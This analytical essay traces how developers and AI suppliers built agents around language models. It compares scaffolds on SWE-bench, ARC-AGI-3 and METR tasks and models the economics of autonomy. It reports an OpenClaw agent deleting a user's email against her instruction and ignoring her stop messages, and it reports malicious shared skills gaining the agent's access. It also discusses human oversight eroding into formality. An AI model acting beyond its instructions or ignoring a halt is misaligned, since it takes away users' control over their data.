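Auto-GPT was the top trending project on GitHub within two weeks and had far outpaced every other open-source AI project. Developers added visual interfaces, plugins and programs for managing several agents. They reported using agents to do market research, review scientific literature, and write and test software. Kahn mentions videos of BabyAGI looking for sales prospects and people who used Auto-GPT to prepare for podcasts.

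These reports show what users wanted to hand over, but they are weak evidence of success because people tend to post the runs that worked. They also come from enthusiasts in the first weeks. Trending on GitHub is a sign of curiosity, not continued use, since a developer can download a program, watch it fail and never open it again.

The programs were free, but OpenAI charged for every call. At launch, the standard version of GPT-4 cost 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of output. A step that sent 6,000 tokens and received 500 cost 21 cents, so a run of 100 such steps cost $21, even if it failed. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk. He also thought these agents could become far more powerful than the models inside them, and hard to control.

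Nobody seems to have kept a systematic count of failures in these first weeks, but even sympathetic observers considered the programs unreliable. In the discussion under *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a forum post from April 2023, one user admitted he had underestimated how much his own constant corrections contributed when he used a chat model. Auto-GPT ran without such corrections in continuous mode. Another commenter was alarmed that "a bunch of garbage python code wrapped around an API" worked even slightly, and expected OpenAI, Google and DeepMind to do the same thing more carefully. A third thought people had been wrong to take comfort in the idea that GPT models were not agents.

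In *On AutoGPT*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a safety plan based on keeping AI systems from being agents can only work if people do not deliberately turn them into agents by wrapping code around them, and people were now doing so in public. Yet he welcomed the experiments because he feared an "agent overhang". If models grew much more capable while nobody built this wrapping code, or scaffolding, the first good scaffold could turn a very powerful model into a very powerful agent almost overnight. Experimenting with GPT-4 let people learn how such agents failed while they were still weak. His argument implies that a supplier who discouraged wrapping for several years and then lost control of it might face a more abrupt change than one who had allowed it all along.

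### What suppliers built

Between 2023 and 2026 the leading suppliers began to sell parts of the scaffold, and later all of it. Their own announcements give these dates:

| Date | Product | What the supplier added |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI: ChatGPT plugins | Tools inside ChatGPT, including a web browser and a Python interpreter |
| 13 June 2023 | OpenAI: function calling | A standard format for commands, and models trained to use it |
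| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic: computer use | A model that reads screenshots and returns mouse and keyboard commands |
| 25 November 2024 | Anthropic: Model Context Protocol | An open standard for connecting models to tools and data |
| 23 January 2025 | OpenAI: Operator | A complete agent with its own hosted browser |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Code | A complete agent for programming |
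| 11 March 2025 | OpenAI: Agents SDK | A library for building agents |
| 9 April 2025 | Google: Agent Development Kit | A library for building agents |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent | A complete agent inside ChatGPT |
| 29 September 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Agent SDK | The scaffold behind Claude Code, for customers to build on |
| 12 January 2026 | Anthropic: Cowork | A complete agent for office work with the user's files |

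Function calling replaced one of the least reliable parts of a home-made scaffold, the agreed markers around each command. A developer could send a list of functions with each question, and the model would return the name of one and the values to use, in a standard format. The developer's code still had to run the function, so the interface remained answer-only. But OpenAI had trained the models to detect when a function would help and to fill in its values correctly, so customers who called the answer-only interface were by then getting a model with some training for action.

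The Model Context Protocol made wrapping a model less work by standardizing how scaffolds connect to services. Previously, a developer who wanted to connect five scaffolds to ten services might have had to write 50 connections. If every scaffold and service follows the standard, 15 pieces of code are enough, one for each. The standard is open, so a customer can use it with any supplier's model, including one sold only for answering questions.

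With computer use, Anthropic sold a model that could choose where to click, but the customer had to provide the computer. Three months later, the programmer Simon Willison compared it with OpenAI's Operator. Claude's version required users to run a container, an isolated software environment, on their own hardware, whereas OpenAI ran a Chrome browser for them in the cloud. Operator therefore moved the scaffold from the customer to the supplier. Willison described the early Operator as understandably cautious and said it often asked the user questions. He illustrated it with a restaurant booking, a task natbot had done unreliably in 2022.

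ChatGPT agent extended this to a virtual computer inside the chat service. Android Authority found that it could fill out forms and log into accounts with passwords the user supplied. The reviewer saw great potential in it but at times compared it to a toddler struggling to walk. Two years after Auto-GPT, even OpenAI still had trouble making a browser agent dependable.

The more important change was in how developers trained their models. In April 2023 Latent Space rated prompting methods such as ReAct above models trained specifically to use tools, including Adept's ACT-1. It also offered the rule of thumb that whenever a company trains a model for a task, engineers can get an ordinary model to do it sooner, though less efficiently, by writing code around it. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach its models o3 and o4-mini when and how to use tools.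 By then, a customer who wrote code around a leading model was adding a second scaffold to a model that its developer had already trained to work inside one.

### OpenClaw

The closest recent counterpart to Auto-GPT is OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on the user's own computer. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under another name. It connects a model, usually one the user pays a supplier for, to the user's files, programs and messaging accounts. The user gives it instructions through an app such as WhatsApp, and it can also start itself on a schedule to check for tasks. When Steinberger introduced the final name at the end of January 2026, he reported two million visitors in one week and more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like. As with Auto-GPT, these numbers measure interest rather than regular use.

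Reports of failures arrived just as quickly. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described how OpenClaw had started deleting her email. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. It had obeyed on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the scaffold summarized its history to save space. The summary left out her instruction, which existed only in the context. She sent messages telling it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer to halt it.

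Strangers could also cause harm through "skills", packages of instructions and code that OpenClaw users share to teach the agent new tasks. Koi Security examined 2,857 skills in early 2026 and found that 341 were malicious. Once installed, a malicious skill has whatever access the agent has, which may include the user's email and passwords.

OpenClaw became popular even though customers could already buy complete agents from the suppliers by early 2026. Many evidently wanted an agent that ran on their own machine, stayed on all day and had fewer restrictions. But OpenClaw is poor evidence about predictors, since most users connected it to models that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had trained to use tools. Natbot, though crude, is better evidence for anyone considering selling goal-free systems.

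### Did wrapping lead suppliers to sell agents?

On one reading of this history, customer demand led the suppliers to build agents. OpenAI sold a model that produced text, developers turned it into agents, and the suppliers built their own after those agents attracted interest. If so, a company that sells only predictors should expect its customers to push it toward agents too. On the other reading, the laboratories had always meant to build agents, and the developers' versions were incidental and came first because wrapping a model is quick.

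The dates rule out the simplest form of the first reading. OpenAI announced plugins a week before Auto-GPT appeared, so Auto-GPT cannot have prompted them. In the announcement, OpenAI named WebGPT, which dates from December 2021, among the earlier work behind its browsing tool. Adept had raised $415 million by April 2023, according to Kahn, to build commercial assistants of this kind, and much of that money must have been committed before Auto-GPT appeared. In December 2016, three and a half years before it sold GPT-3, OpenAI had already released Universe, a platform for training AI agents to use a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse.

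Earlier wrapping could still have had an influence. Shameem's browser experiment came six months before WebGPT, and ReAct and LangChain came five months before plugins. But a research project takes months, so the order of publication is weak evidence of who had the idea first. Friedman acknowledged both an outside developer and a company that was training an agent, which is more informative than the dates. Ideas were passing in both directions between people, several of whom had worked for the same firms.

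There is better evidence that customers influenced the form of agent products than that they influenced the decision to make them. OpenAI released function calling 75 days after Auto-GPT appeared, standardising something that developers were already doing by hand. It presented function calling as a product for developers, although the feature also drew on what the company had learned from plugins. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Steinberger to work on personal agents, a clear example of a supplier taking up an outside developer's work, but by then it had been selling agents for a year.

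Both readings may also confuse a common cause with direct influence. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016, Gwern predicted that users would prefer agents to tools unless the agents were considerably worse, because people want a job done more than they want advice about it. If he is right, this demand drove both developers and laboratories, and suppliers would have built agents even if nobody had wrapped GPT-3. Public dates cannot show whether common demand or direct influence was responsible. Internal plans from 2020 to 2022 might, and so would a case in which a large supplier refused to sell agents while its customers kept building them.

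OpenAI never tried to limit its customers to answers, and within 14 months of opening its service it was advertising Codex for executing commands. The period from June 2020 to March 2023 therefore provides little evidence about how a supplier committed to selling only answers would fare. It provides more evidence about customers, who could buy little from OpenAI except text for almost three years. Some of them built agents throughout that time, but the results remained demonstrations and toys with a small following.

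Within weeks of GPT-4's release, many hobbyists were wrapping models in code to make agents. The method had hardly changed since Shameem used GPT-3 to shop, so the timing suggests that a better model attracted more people, although ChatGPT had by then introduced millions of people to the technology and LangChain had made the code easy to write. If the better model was the reason, a supplier whose predictor was much better than its rivals' would give customers more reason to build agents on it.

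## How much of an agent's ability comes from the scaffold

The agents that developers built on GPT-3 were unreliable, but demonstrations such as natbot do not show whether the model or the scaffold limited them. Researchers can run one model in several scaffolds to measure how much a customer can gain by writing better code, then run several models in one scaffold to measure how much depends on the supplier's model. For a company that wants to sell predictors, the most useful test would compare a model trained only to predict with a model trained to act, using the same scaffold for both.

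Agent leaderboards rarely hold the scaffold or the model constant. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, points out that scores on SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, combine the effects of the scaffold, the model and the configuration. For example, Codex CLI sends work to four models, while mini-swe-agent uses one. Agents also differ in how many attempts they make, so one that writes 40 mediocre solutions and submits the best may outscore one that keeps improving a single good solution.

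### Fixing bugs with and without a loop

Each SWE-bench task consists of a problem reported on GitHub and the code of the affected Python project. The system has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The full benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 projects, and a subset called SWE-bench Lite has 300, mostly bug fixes.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, with different code around it. In the simplest version, a search program found the files that best matched the problem report, and the model wrote a fix in a single answer. Another version let the model work in a loop with an ordinary Linux command line. The paper's own system, also called SWE-agent, is a ReAct loop with extra commands designed for a language model.

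| GPT-4 Turbo with | SWE-bench Lite tasks solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| File search and a single answer | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Loop with a command line | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% | $1.67 |

On the full benchmark, the same model scored 1.31% with a single answer and 12.47% with SWE-agent, so the whole difference came from the scaffold and from spending about 12 times as much.

Some of the gain came from small conveniences. SWE-agent shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and rejects edits that break the program's syntax. Showing whole files instead lowered the score on Lite from 18.0% to 12.7%. A search command that displayed matches one by one was worse than no search command. The agent solved 12.0% of tasks with it and 15.7% without it, because the model tended to step through every match and use up its budget. A customer can make and test all of these changes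 without the supplier's help.

Models that gave better answers did not always make better agents. Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79% of the full benchmark with single answers, nearly three times GPT-4 Turbo's rate. In SWE-agent it solved 10.46%, less than GPT-4 Turbo did. Yang and colleagues had designed the commands around GPT-4 Turbo, which may explain part of the reversal. They also tried two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, and both were subpar as agents. Llama 3 could take in only about 8,000 tokens, too few for a long run. A supplier therefore can't infer from how well its predictor answers questions how well it would work as an agent.

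#### Agentless

The comparison in the table is hard on the single answer, which had one cheap attempt. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked how well a program could do with many answers but no agent. Their program takes the same steps for every bug:

1. It shows GPT-4o the project's list of files and asks which ones probably need changing. A similarity search adds more candidates.
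2. It shows the model an outline of the three likeliest files and then the relevant code, and asks for the exact places to edit. It asks for these places four times.
3. It requests ten fixes for each of the four sets of places, 40 in all.
4. It asks the model for tests that reproduce the bug, runs the project's existing tests and the best new one on the candidate fixes, and submits the commonest fix among those that do best.

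Agentless runs tests, but it is not an agent because the model never chooses what happens next. It solved 96 of the 300 Lite tasks (32.00%) at an average cost of $0.70. No open-source agent in the comparison did better, and the best one using GPT-4o, AutoCodeRover-v2, solved 30.67%. Some commercial agents scored higher, up to 43.00%, but their makers had not published the code, so Xia and colleagues could not check how they worked.

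This result weakens the case that SWE-agent succeeded because it was an agent. Much of its advantage over a single answer may have come from finding the right code and getting several chances to fix it, and a fixed program can provide both. But Agentless depends on its programmers working out the steps in advance. That suits bug fixing, where nearly every bug calls for the same steps, but not the wholesaler's missing crate, where the next step depends on the haulage company's reply.

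Fixed pipelines are still in use. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes the Agentless approach as still competitive. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) adopts a simplified version and uses reinforcement learning to train its model to write better fixes. The model in that pipeline doesn't have to plan actions or operate tools, which shows that a developer can use reinforcement learning just to improve a model's answers. Meanwhile mini-SWE-agent, a later relative of SWE-agent, gives the model only a general command line. Newer models may need less help from the scaffold.

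Xia and colleagues read all the tasks in SWE-bench Lite and found that 4.3% contained the exact fix in the problem report, 10.0% lacked essential information and 5.0% suggested a misleading solution. OpenAI then released a screened set, SWE-bench Verified, but in February 2026 it reported faulty tests in that set as well, and signs that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The 2024 results are weak evidence of how well agents program now, but they are still useful for comparing scaffolds around one model, since any flaw in a task affected every scaffold.

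### Scaffolds measured in training compute

A gain of ten points on one test can't be compared directly with a gain of ten points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trained a model with computation *C*, and a scaffold raises its score. If reaching that score without the scaffold would take *C′*, the gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means the scaffold raised the score as much as using five times the training computation would have.

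Davidson and colleagues' main example of an agent is LATS, a scaffold that tries several sequences of actions, scores them and returns to the most promising. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 without it. They estimated that OpenAI had used ten times as much computation to train GPT-4 as GPT-3.5, so LATS improved performance by more than a tenfold increase in training computation did. But LATS also used about 80 times as much computation to solve each problem.

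They applied the same measure to other ways of improving a finished model, some of which require further training:

| Method | Gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS scaffold | over 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| WebGPT: training on records of people browsing | over 13 on question answering | 0.01% | no increase |
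| InstructGPT: training to follow instructions | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | no increase |

A customer with answer-only access can add LATS but can't do the training in the other rows. The customer also pays for a scaffold on every task, whereas a supplier pays for training once. The very large figure for InstructGPT partly reflects how badly GPT-3 followed instructions beforehand, which made a very cheap improvement look equivalent to a very expensive one. Still, a supplier that left out such training to keep its predictor free of goals would make the predictor much less convenient for customers who build scaffolds.

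Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from other teams' published results, without running experiments of their own, and had little confidence in any single figure. They gave no figure for many scaffolds because a model without one could not do the task at all. A bare language model can't play Minecraft or operate a chemistry robot, however much computation went into its training. The measure therefore omits the cases in which a scaffold makes the greatest difference. HumanEval is also now too easy to distinguish leading models.

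### One model, very different scores

The largest recent gap between scaffolds appears on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that do not explain their rules or goals. A model scores higher by completing levels in fewer actions, relative to people who played the same games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newest model with two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold is the same for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features of OpenAI's service that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories (compaction).

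| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

The best scores, 62.7% without the scaffold and 99.9% with it, come from different effort settings. The scaffold added about 36 points at the maximum setting and about 45 at the high setting. It also reduced the cost at both settings.

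OpenAI had found a similar gap for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at each step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so part of the gain came from matching the model's training conditions. OpenAI sells the features it recommended, but ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra support its claim.

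OpenAI stores the hidden reasoning, and the customer's code refers to it by an identification number without ever receiving it. The wholesaler's loop sends back only what the model has visibly written, so it is closer to the Standard scaffold. A supplier that kept its service stateless would limit every customer to a similar setup. The customer could ask the model to write fuller notes, which might recover some of the lost performance. Hidden reasoning can't fully explain the difference between the scaffolds, since Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with the reasoning setting at "none".

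Press comparisons often mixed the effects of model and scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard scaffold. In that scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, 55 points higher than Sol. Changing the scaffold and the effort setting added the other 37 points.

#### The October 2026 study

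In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same public games in scaffolds built on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. His baseline scaffold, which contains nothing specific to the games, gives the model a command line, Python, a folder for its files and a short script that prompts it to continue if it stops early. The specialised scaffold sorts the model's observations by level and attempt, manages restarts and requires the model to describe the game's rules in writing, but adds no facts about the games.

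| Model and effort | Baseline: score, cost | Specialised scaffold: score, cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6%, 9.4 | 53.2%, 64.1 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5%, 16.1 | 71.1%, 63.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8%, 16.3 | 92.2%, 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6%, 15.3 | 97.9%, 26.3 |

Costs are in millions of tokens, weighted roughly by price. The middle two rows allow a comparison at the same effort. For a user of GPT-5.5 with the baseline scaffold, switching to the newer model would add 20 points at almost no extra cost, while switching to the specialised scaffold would add 21 points but quadruple the cost. On these games, upgrading the model was therefore a much cheaper way to improve the agent.

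The scaffold's advantage shrinks from 26 points in the first row to 8 in the last, which fits the idea that stronger models need less help. But a score of 89.6% leaves little room for improvement. The specialised scaffold closed about 35% of the weakest configuration's gap to a perfect score and 79% of the strongest one's, so one could equally argue that its value grew.

One of Rodionov's changes shows that a little code can raise an agent's scores. He replaced the instruction to continue until the task was complete with one to stop and report whenever the model met a problem or was unsure. A script, rather than a person, answered each report with a reminder of the goal and the suggestion to reread the task description if necessary. Mean scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, and scores on a set of mazes rose in seven comparisons out of eight. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical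 command-line tasks, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. Rodionov could not tell whether his scaffolds helped the model use its information better or just made it do more work.

Including OpenAI's July results, GPT-5.6 Sol has four scores at maximum effort on the same 25 games: 13.3%, 38.3%, 89.6% and 97.9%. The experiments differed in more than the scaffold, because Rodionov also gave the model pictures of each screen and a general description of how the games work. Even so, the ability to write and run programs probably explains much of the jump from 38.3% to 89.6%. A customer can give that ability to any model that writes code.

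### Simple loops against commercial agents

On longer software tasks, the choice between competent scaffolds seems to matter little. METR measures agents by their 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR usually tests models in two scaffolds of its own. One is a plain ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before each action, several copies propose actions, others rate the proposals, and only the top-rated action runs.

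*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared those two commercial products with the scaffolds ReAct and Triframe, after readers asked whether commercial products would do much better. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 ran in both Codex and Triframe. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

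The products may have been at a disadvantage because companies design them for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present. METR thought GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model meant for that scaffold, might do better, but doubted it would more than double the time horizon.

The huge gaps on ARC-AGI-3 don't necessarily contradict this, because the scaffolds there differed in more basic ways. METR's loops and the commercial products all let the model run commands and see the results, while ARC Prize's Standard scaffold offers no such tools and discards the model's reasoning. Withholding something the model needs can ruin its performance, but once a scaffold provides the essentials, further engineering adds little. In SWE-agent's results, too, moving from a single answer to a plain command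 line brought a larger gain than then adding specially designed commands.

*General Agent Evaluation* describes a test of every combination of five general-purpose agents, three models and six benchmarks, covering software, customer service, research and personal assistance. According to Rodionov's summary of the project's comparison of commercial models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of agent, though the agent still mattered.

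This is encouraging for someone who wants to build an agent around a leading commercial model, because a loop like the one published in 2022 does nearly as well as a professional product on METR's tasks. But Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 had learned to use tools before release. METR's result shows that models trained as agents need little code, and leaves open how capable the same code would make a model without that training.

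### What training to act adds

The direct test would compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a version of the same model trained to act, using the same scaffold and the same long tasks for both. A fair comparison is hard because base models tend to miss the agreed format for commands. Researchers then have to add examples or rewrite the loop, so the scaffold is no longer the same. METR had this problem with old models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have needed significant changes to the scaffold. This is partly why METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier series.

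WebGPT provides an approximate comparison. OpenAI kept the text browser the same and varied how many records of human browsing it used to train GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues conclude from the results that training on eight times as many records improved performance more than replacing a 13-billion-parameter model with a 175-billion-parameter one. Every model in that comparison was trained on some records, so it lacks a model with no browsing training. The results still suggest that training a model to use particular tools can improve performance more than making it much larger, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

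The history of time horizons is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Reid and colleagues, who credit reinforcement learning for much of agents' ability, use METR's chart to show rapid improvement since late 2024. But the models released in that period also had better text training and more computing power, so the chart can't show how much of the improvement came from learning to act.

In ReAct's household and shopping tests, however, PaLM, a text model not trained as an agent, beat the trained agents. Those agents were small and specialised, and the tasks ended within about 50 steps. Small error rates compound on longer tasks, so even a modest improvement per step from training would make a large difference to the result. A good text model in a scaffold therefore probably makes a usable agent for short tasks, with training mattering more as tasks get longer. Nobody has measured how much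 difference training makes for a modern model in the way a seller of predictors would need.

### From chat models to a predictor

Even a clear result for a base model would apply only partly to Scientist AI. GPT-3 and PaLM were trained on many plans, commands and programs written by people, and could continue one plausibly. Later chat models were also trained to follow instructions. A predictor that returns only a probability does neither, so an agent built on it must get its candidate actions from another model and is also limited by what that model can do.

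The predictor might make up for this by judging better. Judgement was a weak point in Agentless. GPT-4o's tests reproduced the reported bug in 213 of the 300 tasks, but only 94 of those tests reported the bug as solved when run on the human developers' actual fix. The program therefore often had to choose among 40 candidate fixes using a faulty test or no test. If each candidate has an independent 5% chance of being right, at least one will be right 87% of the time, but a random pick will be right only 5% of the time. Where the system's success rate falls between those figures depends on how well it chooses.

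Some evidence suggests that a good judge is valuable. The method in Davidson and colleagues' table that picks the best of 100 solutions uses a verifier, a model trained to estimate how likely a proposed solution is to be correct. A verifier is close to a probability-only predictor for a single subject. Although it wrote none of the solutions, adding it helped as much as using at least 26 times the training computation. The problems were mathematical word problems, and every training example had a known right answer, which business decisions seldom have.

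Bengio's training method is meant to produce good judgement more generally. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that most training text would be tagged as a "communication act", meaning that somebody said it, whether or not it is true. A much smaller set of statements, such as proven theorems and scientific measurements, would be tagged as facts. The model would learn to explain why people said what they said, and a customer could then ask it about the facts. If many people write that the Earth is flat, for example, the best explanation is that they share a false belief. A chat model choosing the wholesaler's next step tends to pick what a clerk would typically write. Scientist AI would instead estimate whether the step would work, so it might avoid mistakes that clerks commonly make.

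Bengio acknowledges that for most topics, including what people want, the data contain only people's claims and no verified facts. The predictor would have to infer the truth behind those claims, for example when judging whether a haulage company will answer an email. It is therefore reasonable to hope that the design would improve judgement about everyday actions, but nobody has demonstrated this yet.

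#### Learning to act from records

Gwern has argued that agents learn better than tools, and one could object on similar grounds that a predictor that never practises will always be a poor guide to action. Bengio replies that a predictor can learn from recorded sequences of actions and their results, without reinforcement learning. For example, a model that can explain a log of how thousands of clerks traced missing crates should be able to predict which steps tend to succeed.

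WebGPT gives this reply some support, because the gain from more browsing records came from imitating people, without reinforcement learning. In ReAct's shopping test, adding reinforcement learning to imitation slightly raised the average score, which gives credit for partial matches, but it also did not increase the share of purchases that met every requirement. These were short tasks with older models, and the reply is untested at scale.

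Records also have gaps, because they mostly cover situations that competent people get into. A scaffold that has emailed the wrong company twice and misread the answer may be in a situation that no clerk's log contains, where the predictor has to rely on its general understanding of the world. An agent in training gets into many such situations through its own mistakes and is rewarded when it recovers.

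A supplier could fill some of the gaps with logs from other companies' agents, including logs of their failures. Davidson and colleagues found that training a small model on a larger model's explanations gave a gain of about 10 using 2.5% of the original computation, so skill can pass from one model to another through text. A predictor could learn from the logs how reinforcement-trained agents recover from errors, without reinforcement training of its own. Its supplier would then depend on other companies continuing to train agents.

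## Why customers want autonomy and what withholding it changes

A mediocre agent built on a predictor can still be worth having. The bicycle wholesaler only needs something better than its current arrangement, which may be a clerk who reads the predictor's answers and sends the emails. The wholesaler wants a firm delivery date, and it can combine the predictor, the scaffold and the clerk's time however it likes to get one.

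Customers want autonomy if they would be better off letting a task run without human decisions along the way. A supplier that offers only predictors makes autonomy more expensive, because customers have to build the agent themselves and pay for every call, but they still have the same reason to want it.

### The choice for a single task

A customer can compare two arrangements by what each leaves over per task:

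> left over = success rate × value − calls − labour − failures − share of building cost

The success rate is the share of tasks that end as the customer wanted, and the value is what one success is worth. Calls are payments to the supplier for answers, and labour is the cost of staff time. Failures are the failure rate times the average cost of fixing a failed task. The last term is the cost of writing and maintaining the scaffold, divided by the number of tasks it will handle.

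The figures below are invented. A finished task is worth 100, fixing a failed one costs 50, and the scaffold costs 2,000 and handles 1,000 tasks.

| | Success rate × value | Calls | Labour | Failures | Building | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapped agent | 0.80 × 100 = 80 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 64 |
| Person acting on the answers | 0.95 × 100 = 95 | 0.20 | 40 | 2.50 | 0 | 52.30 |
| Wrapped agent under restrictions | 0.80 × 100 = 80 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 48 |

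The agent fails four times as often as the person, but it saves 40 in labour and comes out 11.70 ahead per task. If restrictions on repeated calls raise its bill from 4 to 20, using the person is 4.30 better, so the wholesaler drops the agent. It still wants one as much as before, because it would gain 11.70 per task, or 11,700 over 1,000 tasks, if it could buy calls at the old price. It would pay up to that much for a way around the restriction, such as a rival's agent or an open-weight model.

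Other changes can also reverse the choice. Each row of the next table changes one figure and keeps the rest at their values from before the restrictions.

| | Figure assumed | The person wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's calls per task | 4 | above 15.70 |
| Agent's success rate | 0.80 | below about 0.72 |
| Cost of putting a failed task right | 50 | above 128 |
| Tasks that share the building cost | 1,000 | below about 146 |

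A hospital might buy only advice, even if agents are cheap, because failures are expensive. If a failed task costs 500, the hospital loses an average of 26 per task with an agent but still gains 29.80 when a person acts on the advice. The number of tasks also matters, because a customer has little reason to write a scaffold for a job that comes up twice a year.

A supplier can influence the agent's success rate as well as the price of calls, and its interest in selling a better predictor works against the restriction. Suppose an improved predictor raises the agent's success rate from 0.80 to 0.90 and the person's from 0.95 to 0.97. The person gains less because he was already right nearly every time. Even with calls at 20, the customer is now left with 63 using the agent and 55.30 using the person, so a restriction that was strong enough before the improvement is now too weak.

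The wholesaler can also choose a middle option, in which a clerk approves the agent's emails. Suppose the clerk's time costs 10 and the approvals raise the agent's success rate to 0.93. The supervised agent then yields a profit of 73.50 before the restriction and 57.50 after it, more than either alternative in both cases. A customer in this position wants some autonomy but not the maximum, and more expensive calls would reduce its profit without changing what it does.

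#### How realistic the figures are

The assumed success rate of 0.80 may be generous. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Anthropic had Claude judge its own success in a sample of real use from November 2025. In requests sent by customers' programs, Claude succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. At a 60% success rate, the wrapped agent would leave only 34. In the chat product, where users can correct Claude as they go, the success rate fell much more slowly as tasks got longer. Both sets of figures predate several generations of models, and a model can misjudge its own work.

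There is also no labour saving if the firm keeps paying the clerk and he does nothing else useful. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes few layoffs but reduced hiring. Firms seem to get much of the saving later, by leaving jobs unfilled. Interviewees also said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI, which would add to the building cost but might raise the value of each task.

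Anthropic found "weak price sensitivity" among its business customers, whose usage seemed to depend more on what the models could do and on the economic value of automating a task. With the invented figures, the wholesaler likewise keeps using the agent's calls until they become nearly four times as expensive. But customers who ignore ordinary price differences might still react to a fivefold rise.

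### Gwern's argument that tools lose to agents

Gwern argues that a market would abandon tools even if they gave excellent advice, partly because the person acting on it is slow. He applies Amdahl's law from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, and everything else becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*) times faster. In his example, a human overseer causes half the delay in a high-frequency trading program. However much the firm speeds up everything else, the program can never trade more than twice as fast as before, a crippling handicap against rivals without an overseer.

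As AI gets faster, removing the person from the process speeds up the work by a larger factor. Suppose an errand takes ten minutes, five for the model and five for the clerk. Removing the clerk halves the time. If the model becomes ten times faster, the errand takes five and a half minutes with the clerk and half a minute without him, so removing him makes it eleven times faster.

Gwern adds that the person may eventually make the results worse. In advanced chess, where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting their opponents' human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. He sees a similar change in drone warfare, where the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its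 aircraft, and operational pressure was turning human control into a formality.

Figures from Anthropic support the point about slowness. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They turned instead to monitoring the agents' work and building tools that showed what the agents were doing. So people remained in charge, but presumably read only part of the output. Anthropic is not a typical employer, since it makes the agents and has reorganised its work around them.

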